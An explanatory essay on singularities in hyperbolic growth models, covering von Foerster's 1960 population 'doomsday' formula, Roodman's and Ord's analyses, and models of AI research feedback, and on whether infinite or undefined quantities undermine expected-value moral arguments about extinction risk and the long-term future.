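# Whether infinite or undefined quantities in singularity models undermine the moral reasoning built on them

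## What is a singularity in a growth model, and which moral arguments use one?

A singularity in a growth model is a finite date at which a quantity, such as world population, economic output or the ability of computers, grows past every bound. Such models predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a model to two thousand years of population figures in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted another to twelve thousand years of economic output. Researchers have recently used these models to study what could happen once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For instance, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when that feedback loop makes growth faster than exponential.

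Economists and moral philosophers are interested in growth singularities because so much would be at stake if anything like one occurred. They usually weigh prospects by multiplying each one's value by its probability, which causes problems when a quantity is infinite. Whether those problems undermine the moral reasoning depends on where the infinity comes from and what role it plays in the argument.

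### The equation

The simplest model of this kind has a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the growing quantity, t is time, dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, and k is a positive constant that scales this rate. The growth exponent r determines how strongly the rate depends on the size of A.

With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed. The percentage growth rate then stays at k for ever and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. An exponential becomes enormous in the end, but on any date you care to name it has a finite value. With r above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate itself climbs as A climbs. This is hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by A^r and integrating gives

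A(t) = [(r − 1)k(t* − t)]^(−1/(r − 1))

where t* is the blow-up date. As t gets close to t* the bracket shrinks towards zero, and a negative power of a number close to zero is huge. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the equation in the same way and means no more by "singularity" than a vertical asymptote at t*: A exceeds every finite level before that date.

With r = 2, k = 0.02 a year and A = 1 today, growth begins at an ordinary 2 percent a year. 1/A starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, reaching zero in year 50, so t* = 50 and A(t) = 50/(50 − t). The last column below shows exponential growth from the same start, with r = 1 and the same k.

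| Year | A with r = 2 | Growth rate, per year | A with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 1.6 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 2.2 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 49.9 | 500 | 1,000% | 2.7 |
| 51 | (−50) | none | 2.8 |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings takes 50 years in total. For most of that time, the two columns look similar.

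The value of −50 in year 51 is meaningless. The expression 50/(50 − t) still satisfies the equation after year 50, but there it traces a separate curve that no path starting from A = 1 today can reach. The model therefore gives no state of the world for year 51, whether a negative economy, a collapse or a plateau.

Population growth is one reason to set r above 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Together, these effects make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, so r = 2. AI could also raise the exponent above 1, but less directly. Economists often assume that new ideas get harder to find, which on its own pushes the exponent below 1. Ord writes their equation as dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where δ is a constant, L is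 the amount of research labour, λ is the return to adding more of it and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. But if the researchers are programs and A is their efficiency, the amount of labour on fixed hardware is proportional to A. L^λ is then proportional to A^λ, and the exponent rises to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

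In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. (Their own r is the ratio λ/β, a different quantity, which equals 1.386.) The time to blow-up is 1/((r − 1) × the starting growth rate), which in the running example is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. Li and colleagues start from a growth rate that would double AI capability every four and a half months if it stayed constant, and their equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. They say this figure illustrates the mathematics and is not a forecast.

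### Other things people call a singularity

Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity", and only one, "infinite progress", is mathematical. Two of the others matter here because they are easy to confuse with it.

One sense of "singularity" is a horizon of prediction. The writer Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the term popular, argued among other things that rapid change or the arrival of minds cleverer than ours would make the future impossible to foresee. This is a claim about what people can know, and it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite.

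The other is an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design a still better machine, and so on. This feedback loop may or may not reach infinity at a finite date. In an example Ord gives, dA/dt equals A multiplied by its own logarithm. A then grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date, so there is no t*, even though the growth would look explosive to anyone living through it.

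*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes machines that overtake humans and later reach infinite ability, which helps to distinguish the two events. Human engineers improve the machines at a steady exponential rate until the machines match the engineers. From then on the machines do their own engineering, and the equation switches to r = 2. If the machines start at a hundredth of human ability and double every 18 months, they match humans around year 10 and reach infinity about two years later. Kendiukhov calls the first event a weak singularity and the second a strong one. The numbers are rough (the measure of ability is processor speed), but a person could clearly expect machines to match humans in year 10 and regard the infinity in year 12 as an artefact of the algebra.

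Sandberg complains that critics have used the mathematical sense to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That is a mistake, and it would be the same mistake to apply the objection to every moral argument about a singularity. The objection applies only to reasoning that relies on the equation's infinity, or on the missing values after it, so it does not affect someone who expects an intelligence explosion that stays finite.

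### Expected value

Most moral arguments about the future are about gambles, since nobody knows how a policy will turn out. The standard way to score a gamble is by its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a health ministry can buy either a proven drug that will save 80 people or an untested one that has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of saving nobody. The proven drug scores 80. The untested drug scores 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100, so it ranks higher. Many people dislike that result, but it is definite enough that they know what they are disputing.

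To apply the same sum to the running example, suppose that the hyperbolic curve has an even chance of being right, that A otherwise stays at 1, and that value equals A. The expected value is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 for year 40 and 25.5 for year 49. The sum can't be calculated for year 51 because the curve gives no value for A in that year.

Setting value equal to A was a simplification, and a real argument has to distinguish outcome, utility and value. The *outcome* is what happens, such as each person consuming 50 times as much as today. *Utility* is a number for how good that outcome is for one person in one year. The *value* of a whole future is the total utility of everyone alive in it, added up over the years, often with later years counting for less. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an economist's study of growth and extinction risk, measures social welfare this way.

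Converting outcomes to utility can change the numbers a great deal. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one, and they often use the logarithm of consumption as utility. If A is consumption, the values 5, 50 and 500 in the running example have logarithms of about 1.6, 3.9 and 6.2, so the increase from 50 to 500 in the last year before blow-up adds only as much utility as the increase from 5 to 50. But the logarithm has no maximum, so infinite consumption would still have infinite utility.

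It also matters what A measures. Ord imagines an AI system whose average time between failures goes to infinity on some date. This is mathematically a singularity, but it only means that the system's reliability reaches 100 percent, and the benefit to its owners could well be finite. An infinite A can therefore undermine a moral argument only if the moral value of A is also infinite, or if the argument depends on outcomes after t* and the model has none.

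### The moral arguments at stake

To examine how much extinction risk a growth explosion would justify, Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, the best policy is to run it for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and humanity has faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones then supposes that the AI delivers infinite consumption at once. With the same kind of utility, any risk of extinction short of certainty becomes acceptable, because any chance of infinite utility outweighs everything finite. Jones finds that unappealing and prefers utility functions with a maximum.

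A related question is how valuable it would be to hasten or delay an explosion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers people now alive, who have perhaps 40 years left on average and might have 1,400 if a superintelligence cured ageing. Launching at once with a probability x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which allows x to be as high as 97 percent. Most of the paper then concerns when waiting for safer methods is better still. For whole civilisations, Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows that making all progress happen a year earlier is a gain if humanity's end date stays the same, but a loss if the end also comes a year earlier. Models with an endless future can't capture this difference because they have no end date.

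The remaining argument concerns how much survival matters if the future could be vast. Thornley, in a *Summary* of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, calculates that if humanity has even a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another billion years, at ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion. With that many lives at stake, a small reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything else. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of the stars by more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years.

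These arguments depend on a singularity to different degrees. Jones puts one directly into the calculation. The others, as stated, use large finite numbers, such as 1,400 years or 100 trillion lives. *Astronomical Waste* sets aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, and the 2026 paper notes in a footnote that, once one admits stranger possibilities, expected lifespan may be infinite with or without superintelligence. These arguments run into undefined quantities when someone uses a hyperbolic curve to estimate the size of the benefit. If a policy makes the growth in the running example happen one year earlier, the gain in year 48 is easy to state, since A is 50 instead of 25. In year 49.5, A is 100 on the original path but has no value on the earlier one, so the difference between them is undefined.

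The objection is that expected-value reasoning needs a finite number for how good each outcome would be, and a growth model with a singularity doesn't always supply one. The outcome may be infinitely good at the blow-up date, and the model gives no outcome at all after it. An infinite good multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a careful policy that makes the singularity almost certain gets the same score as a reckless one that leaves it a one-in-a-million chance. Where the model gives no outcome, there is nothing to multiply. In both cases the calculation can't be used to compare the options, so it doesn't support any moral conclusion about them.

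## Do the people who build these models believe the infinity?

Most modellers don't share the objection's assumption that something in the world becomes infinite on the date of a singularity. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will happen, and says that researchers usually expect reality to depart from the curve before t*. That leaves open when it will depart and what will happen afterwards. The date of one of these predictions has already passed, so there is now some evidence on both questions.

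### The population curve that ended in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, began *Doomsday* with the way animal populations usually grow. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding slows them down, and then their number levels off. The three thought humans might be an exception because people communicate and so can join forces against natural hazards. A larger population may therefore be better at keeping its members alive, so they let the growth rate rise with population size, where the usual models had it fall.

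To test the idea they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. With a power of 0.99, r is 1 + 1/0.99, or about 2.01, so the curve has almost the same shape as the running example. It typically misses the estimates by about 7 percent. The blow-up date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its stated error is 5.5 years either way, so the exact day is meaningless. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

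The authors probably didn't believe in the infinity either. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population constant by cutting births to a little over two per family, which would have made no sense if they thought the infinity was inevitable. They also ran the formula backwards and found a solitary first human 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as they understood it. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back, in effect admitting that the formula has a limited range.

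In public, though, von Foerster defended the paper as serious. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, drawing on von Foerster's archive, reports that he had trained as a magician and that he once sent the journal Science a withering rebuttal of a critical letter, then learned just before publication that the letter was a joke. Other people used the paper in earnest. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) mentions a chemical industry witness who cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue for pesticides, and a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court in which it served as evidence that the state had no compelling reason to favour a larger population.

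The formula matched the real population well for three decades. Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) puts its figure for 1990 at about 5.0 billion, and the real population had passed 5 billion by 1987. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the real total began to fall behind the formula around 1993. The formula gives 26.6 billion for 2020 and about 205 billion for the start of 2026, while the UN's estimate for 2026 is 8.3 billion.

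But the equation had stopped describing population growth long before 1993. Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026, so it should have climbed from about 1.5 percent in 1960 to 2.9 percent in 1993. By Roodman's figures, the real rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Because the real rate was above the formula's in the 1960s, population pulled ahead of the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the 1990s. The population totals therefore seemed to confirm the formula for about 25 years after the growth rate had stopped rising.

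In October 2026, Science published an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall on the paper. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), Birchenall accepts the mathematics but faults the authors for treating the conditions of their own time as permanent. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have made a similar mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall illustrates the same error in reverse by applying Japan's current rate of natural decrease to the whole world, which would empty the planet on 5 May 3108. *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, reports that Birchenall urges the same caution about AI, where progress may be fast and important without being on course to accelerate forever.

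Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, answers that Birchenall missed the irony. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to regulate population well before infinity, and used the equation to show that something would have to. The two views are compatible, because Birchenall is right that the fitted pattern was temporary and Rocha is right that von Foerster and his coauthors already knew this.

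The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article, thinks the feedback may well have been real, with larger populations producing more knowledge, which improved survival and so produced still larger populations. But much of the growth came from falling child mortality, and once few children die, further declines can add little growth. People then chose to have about two children each, with no peoplo-stat to make them. Even if they hadn't, growth would have reached a biological limit. The Week cites an objection from demographers that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes for a baby to develop. The formula's doubling time is about half the time remaining before the infinity, so from around May 2025, eighteen months before that date, it required the population to double faster than this.

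Others have tried to remove the singularity from the curve. One population model from 2025 replaces it with a peak in 2030, about half a century before the peak that the UN projects. The programme for the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, planned in Vienna for the predicted date, included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

The 1960 paper's moral argument for smaller families never depended on the infinity. At 205 billion people, there would be nearly 4,000 for every square mile of land, deserts included. Anyone who finds that intolerable has a reason to act that involves only finite numbers. The argument failed because its forecast was wrong.

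### Adding chance and natural resources

World output has stayed closer to its hyperbola than population has. Roodman hoped that adding random shocks to the model, to represent events like plagues and wars, would soften the paradox by making infinite output possible but not inevitable. In Roodman's stochastic model, random disturbances push output up or down at every moment, and their effects carry forward. Simulated histories that start from the real output figure for 10,000 BCE vary enormously, with one exploding by 3000 BCE and others still not exploding by 5000 CE.

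Nearly all of the paths explode eventually, however. From the ancient starting point, the chance that a path never explodes is about 1 in 100 million. From the actual output of 2019, it is 1 in 10^69. The median blow-up year from that starting point is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Randomness makes so little difference because a shock moves the economy along the curve without changing the curve, which delays the singularity if the shock is bad and brings it forward if the shock is good. After a plague, for example, output is lower and grows more slowly, but its growth still speeds up as output rises.

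The 16 years understate the uncertainty, because they account for chance and imprecise estimates within this one model but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. There are signs that it does. When Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Given the earlier data, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and all four since 1990 were low. Output, like population before it, has lately grown more slowly and steadily than the equation implies. Nobody can yet tell whether that is permanent, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

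The infinity also follows from fairly standard economics, which makes it harder to dismiss as a quirk of curve-fitting. The growth models that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s avoid it by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Once people can invest part of their output in technology, as they do when they pay for research, the model becomes unstable, and under broadly plausible assumptions it explodes. Roodman gives an example with four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input and output start at 1 unit, and in each generation every input grows by an amount equal to output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is the square of the common level of the inputs. Over three generations, the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, and output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764.

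These numbers grow very fast, but they are finite in every generation. The continuous version of the same process is dA/dt = A^2, with time measured in generations. Starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity after exactly one generation, by which time the step-by-step version has reached 2. In the continuous version, every innovation instantly spreads round the world and starts contributing to the next one. Roodman thinks this is one of the simplifications that stop being harmless when growth gets fast.

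Another is the neglect of natural resources. In a further simulation, Roodman includes a stock of resources that production uses up and sunlight slowly replenishes. The extra input brings the explosion forward by a thousand years. The economy then consumes resources much faster than they recover, and output crashes along with them. Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, and notes that the people in the model never change their behaviour in response to the damage. Still, the simulation reproduces the long acceleration of the past without output ever becoming infinite.

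Some researchers treat the blow-up date as a sign that the model will stop applying. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, hold that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. An equation for the liquid may indicate roughly where it stops applying, but it doesn't describe steam. Ord points to a similar practice in physics, where a singularity in a model is often a useful sign that some neglected effect must take over before that point.

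The population curve partly supports this reading. The regime did change within sixty years of the blow-up date, which is close for a curve covering two thousand years. But anyone who expected the change in the 2020s would have been two generations late. So the date is at best an upper limit on how long the old pattern can last.

### What it takes to reach infinity

Roodman's example reaches infinity in one generation or never, depending on how one treats time. Ord works out in general which equations produce a singularity and which produce only very fast growth.

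The first step is to replace kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time for the whole climb is the sum of these pieces:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from today's A to infinity

Here t* counts from today. If the integral converges, meaning it has a finite value, A passes every level before a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. f must also stay positive at every level, or A stops rising. In the running example, f(A) = 0.02A^2 and the integral from 1 to infinity is 50, so the blow-up comes in year 50. For exponential growth, f(A) = 0.02A and the time to reach level A is 50 log A. This time grows without limit as A does, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date.

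The equation in which A multiplies its own logarithm, f(A) = kA log A, falls between those two cases. The time to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of A, which increases very slowly but without limit, so the integral doesn't converge. Take k = 0.02 and start at A = 2.72, where the logarithm is 1 and growth begins at 2 percent a year. By year 50, when the hyperbola would be infinite, A has grown 5.6-fold. By year 100 it has grown about 600-fold, and by year 200 by a factor of about 2 × 10^23. If the logarithm is squared, giving f(A) = 0.02A(log A)^2, growth again begins at 2 percent, but A becomes infinite in year 50.

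Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred the version without the square because he found it hard to explain how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world" (quoted in Ord).

Measurements alone cannot decide between such formulas, because whether A blows up depends on how f behaves at levels of A that nobody has reached. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 may look hyperbolic, but if that pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up and A would still be finite on every date. Ord concludes that without a strong assumption about the form of f, data from a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. The usual equation dA/dt = kA^r is such an assumption. Anyone who measures r = 1.2 today gets an infinity by assuming that the same power law holds at all higher levels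 of A.

The other step in Ord's argument deals with delay. An AI system may help to design its successor, but the successor contributes nothing until somebody has trained it. The *generation time* is how long one trip round such a feedback loop takes. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. A finite number of finite improvements is finite, so a singularity requires infinitely many trips before some date. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. A has a singularity if and only if

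- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who modelled this feedback in 1985, gave an example that meets it. Suppose programs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... comes to four years. Shrinking steps don't always meet the condition, though. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. The first million take more than 14 years, and only finitely many fit before any given date.

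The size of the improvements hardly matters. If each trip takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, so A is still finite after a year even if each trip multiplies it by a billion. Conversely, if the improvements shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, A would still reach infinity if the trips shortened fast enough.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around it, but those gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving how a model is trained takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery takes decades. With a minimum generation time and a constant percentage gain each time around the loop, growth would speed up for a while, settle into a much faster exponential, and later level off at whatever ceiling exists. Demographers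 noticed the same kind of obstacle in the 1960s when they brought up pregnancy.

This argument counts strongly against the infinity but only weakly against drastic change. Ord points out that research running at a constant ten times its normal speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, without a singularity or any change in the shape of the curve. The argument also doesn't apply to harmless infinities, such as the time between failures of a perfectly reliable system. Early descriptions of black holes had another harmless infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. A measure of AI efficiency could have a similar infinity, since even with unlimited computing power, an AI system might still be poor at tasks where nobody can easily score its answers.

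### Whether AI research would accelerate at all

A more basic dispute is whether the feedback is strong enough to keep growth accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two ways AI progress helps AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware fixed.

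Neither kind of progress is sufficient alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks and gets spread thin. Acceleration lasts only if both of these hold:

- λη > β for efficiency
- λμ > (1 − σ)β for capability

As before, λ is the return to extra research and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily output on one task can make up for a shortage on another.

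Dividing the left side of each inequality by the right gives a rate of return, which must be above 1. If m is the lower of the two returns, the growth exponent r in dA/dt = kA^r approaches 1 + β(m − 1), which is above 1 exactly when m is. Tadepalli therefore finds that lasting acceleration and divergence in finite time occur under the same conditions. This follows from using power laws in continuous time. By Ord's argument, lasting acceleration would no longer imply divergence in finite time if each trip round the loop took some minimum amount of time.

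The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anything like this will happen. Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That claim is about fast growth and doesn't involve an infinity. One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Improving computer chips at the historical pace took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since a process with many parts can only go as fast as its slowest part. In addition, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for instance at chess. A claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, and Thorstad finds that the philosophers who defend it haven't supplied any.

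The chess argument is the weakest of these. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Linear progress in ratings is therefore exponential progress in those odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

The other two reasons are serious, and Tadepalli's model includes both. It uses β for the difficulty of finding ideas and treats human-only tasks as a bottleneck, so the remaining disagreement is about magnitudes. From data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and an efficiency return of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above the threshold of 1, though efficiency is only just above it, and both intervals extend well below it. Lasting acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw every input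 from its plausible range. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

An even chance is far from the strong evidence that Thorstad asks for, and the figure is probably somewhat too high. The model leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, either of which could be a bottleneck, and it assumes that the returns stay the same however advanced the technology becomes. But it is hard to call a growth assumption implausible when it holds in about half of the simulations of a model that allows for diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

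Thorstad's criticism differs from the objection about infinity, which holds that the calculation has no number to correct. If Thorstad is right, arguments that rely on explosive growth have an improbable premise, and the expected benefits or losses they cite should be lowered.

### What this leaves of the objection

The case for the infinity is weak. The equation produces one only if a power law holds at levels nobody has observed and the feedback has no minimum delay, and the researchers who use the equation don't expect either condition to hold at every level. A moral argument that assigns infinite value to the blow-up date therefore relies on something the model's builders reject. They can drop the infinity without giving up any of their claims, since they only ever claimed that the curve fits over part of its range.

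The missing outcomes are a bigger problem. If the curve stops applying before t*, someone has to specify when it stops and what replaces it, because the equation does neither. Suppose two possible worlds both follow the running example to year 49, when A is 50. In one, A then stays at 50. In the other, growth has destroyed something it depended on, as in Roodman's simulation with natural resources, and A drops to 0.5. Observers would see the same data in both worlds until year 49. If value equals A, the next ten years are worth 500 in the first world and 5 in the second, compared with 10 if A had never grown.

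The expected value for those ten years is easy to calculate once we assign probabilities to the two worlds. It is 252.5 if they are equally likely and 54.5 if collapse has a 90% chance. Every quantity is finite and well defined, but the answer depends mostly on the probabilities, which can't come from the growth model because both worlds fit it equally well.

Even a finite plateau might not be good. When A stands for the efficiency of AI systems, the equation doesn't represent what those systems do or who controls them, so the same high level of A is compatible with either a cure for ageing or human extinction. Someone deciding whether to hasten or delay the growth has to estimate the chances of each from evidence outside the equation.

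## How does a diverging growth rate make an expected value infinite or undefined?

A moral argument may apply the growth equation literally even if nobody believes the infinity is real. An expected value exists as a finite number only if every possible outcome has a value, each value is finite, and the values multiplied by their probabilities have a finite sum. A growth model with a singularity can break any of these conditions. The outcome is infinite at t*, the time of the singularity, and the model gives no outcome after that. If t* is uncertain, the expected value on a given date can be infinite even when every possible outcome on that date is finite.

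The objection is strongest if we treat these as separate faults, because fixing one can leave the others. Someone could describe life after the singularity in detail, assign a finite value to every year, and still get an infinite average. The arithmetic is simplest if value equals A, as in the running example.

### An infinite outcome and a missing one

In the running example, A = 50/(50 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 50, but in year 50 the formula divides by zero and gives no value. Anyone who enters infinity for that year in an expected value calculation is adding an assumption that doesn't come from the formula. The infinite value then outweighs every finite outcome, however small its nonzero probability.

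A level that is infinite only for an instant doesn't always make the whole future infinitely valuable, because the total value is the area under the curve up to t*. With r = 2, that area is infinite. The stretch from year 49 to year 49.9 adds 115, the stretch from there to year 49.99 adds another 115 in a tenth of the time, and this pattern continues without end. With r = 3 and the same k and starting point, the blow-up comes in year 25 and the area up to then is only 50. The total is infinite if r is 2 or less. It is finite if r is above 2, because the level then rises so suddenly just before t* that the enormous values last too short a time to add up to an infinite total.

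The gap after t* causes a different problem. In *Financial bubbles*, Sornette and Cauwels (2014) use hyperbolic curves to describe prices during a speculative bubble. One of their graphs has a singularity at time step 100 and shows a value of zero from then on, because the model has no solution after the singularity. The zero is harmless in a graph, but in a moral calculation it would mean that everything of value had vanished.

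Suppose again that the hyperbolic curve has a 50% chance of being right and that A otherwise stays at 1. The curve gives no value for A in year 51. If we count the missing value as zero, the expected value is 0.5. If we leave it out and use only the other outcome, the expected value is 1. If we count it as infinite because A was growing toward infinity, the expected value is infinite. The equation gives no reason to prefer any of these choices over the others.

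Sornette and Cauwels report that economists automatically discard models with a singularity, because a proper economic theory is supposed to have a solution at every date. Their own method relies on the singularity, because they take the end of the solution at t* as a sign that the bubble must end around then. In June 2005 they used this method to warn that the American housing market would change radically by the middle of 2006, and prices did peak that year. An investor deciding when to sell doesn't need a description of the market after the crash, but a moral argument about the long-term future needs to describe what happens after t*, because most of the value at stake comes then.

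### The St Petersburg game

An infinite average of finite outcomes sounds like a contradiction, but mathematicians have known an example since the eighteenth century. Daniel Bernoulli published it in the proceedings of the St Petersburg Academy in 1738. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The expected winnings are

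1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is more than any finite number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, it then seems rational to pay any finite fee to play once. Hardly anyone would. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game". At that price, the player loses money in 15 games out of 16.

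Every prize is finite, and the coin is practically certain to land heads sooner or later, but the average prize is infinite because the prizes double as fast as their probabilities halve, so each possible prize adds another dollar to the average. If the prizes grew by only half each time, from $1.50 to $2.25 and so on, the average would be $3. Distributions like the original game's have heavy tails, which means that the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall so slowly that the average may be infinite.

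### An uncertain blow-up date

In a growth model, uncertainty about the blow-up date t* can take the place of the coin. With r = 2 and k = 0.02 as before, A = 50/(t* − t). Suppose t* is equally likely to fall at any time between year 30 and year 70. Because k is fixed, uncertainty about t* is equivalent to uncertainty about A today (t = 0), which could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.67.

At year 30, there is a one-in-two chance that the blow-up is 20 to 40 years away, in which case A is between 1.25 and 2.5. There is a one-in-four chance that it is 10 to 20 years away, with A between 2.5 and 5, and a one-in-eight chance that it is 5 to 10 years away, with A between 5 and 10. Each time A doubles, the probability halves, as in the St Petersburg game. Each band adds about 0.87 to the average of A, and there are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite.

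| Year | Chance that A has a value | Median of those values | Average of those values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 100% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 29 | 100% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 29.99 | 100% | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 100% | 2.5 | infinite |
| 50 | 50% | 5.0 | infinite |
| 60 | 25% | 10.0 | infinite |
| 70 | 0% | none | none |

Before year 30 the average is finite, because even the fastest path has not yet diverged. At year 30 the average becomes infinite but the median barely moves, so most of the possible worlds still look quite ordinary.

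In year 50 the expected value has two faults. Half the probability is on paths that have already blown up, where A has no value. On the remaining paths A is finite, but its average is infinite. Filling in the missing half with finite numbers therefore gives an infinite total, whatever the numbers are. A forecast of misery after the singularity would give the same expected value as a forecast of paradise, provided that both were finite.

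The same reasoning works for any r above 1. Rearranging the formula for A(t) shows that A is above some level a, and hasn't yet blown up, exactly when

0 < t* − t < a^(−(r − 1)) / ((r − 1)k)

The right-hand side is how long A spends above a before the blow-up. If p is the probability per year that t* falls just after date t, the chance that A(t) exceeds a large a is about p times that length of time, so it falls as a^(−(r − 1)). The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all levels a, of the chance that the quantity exceeds a. That integral is finite only if r − 1 is above 1. So among the paths that still have a value, the average is infinite unless r is above 2.

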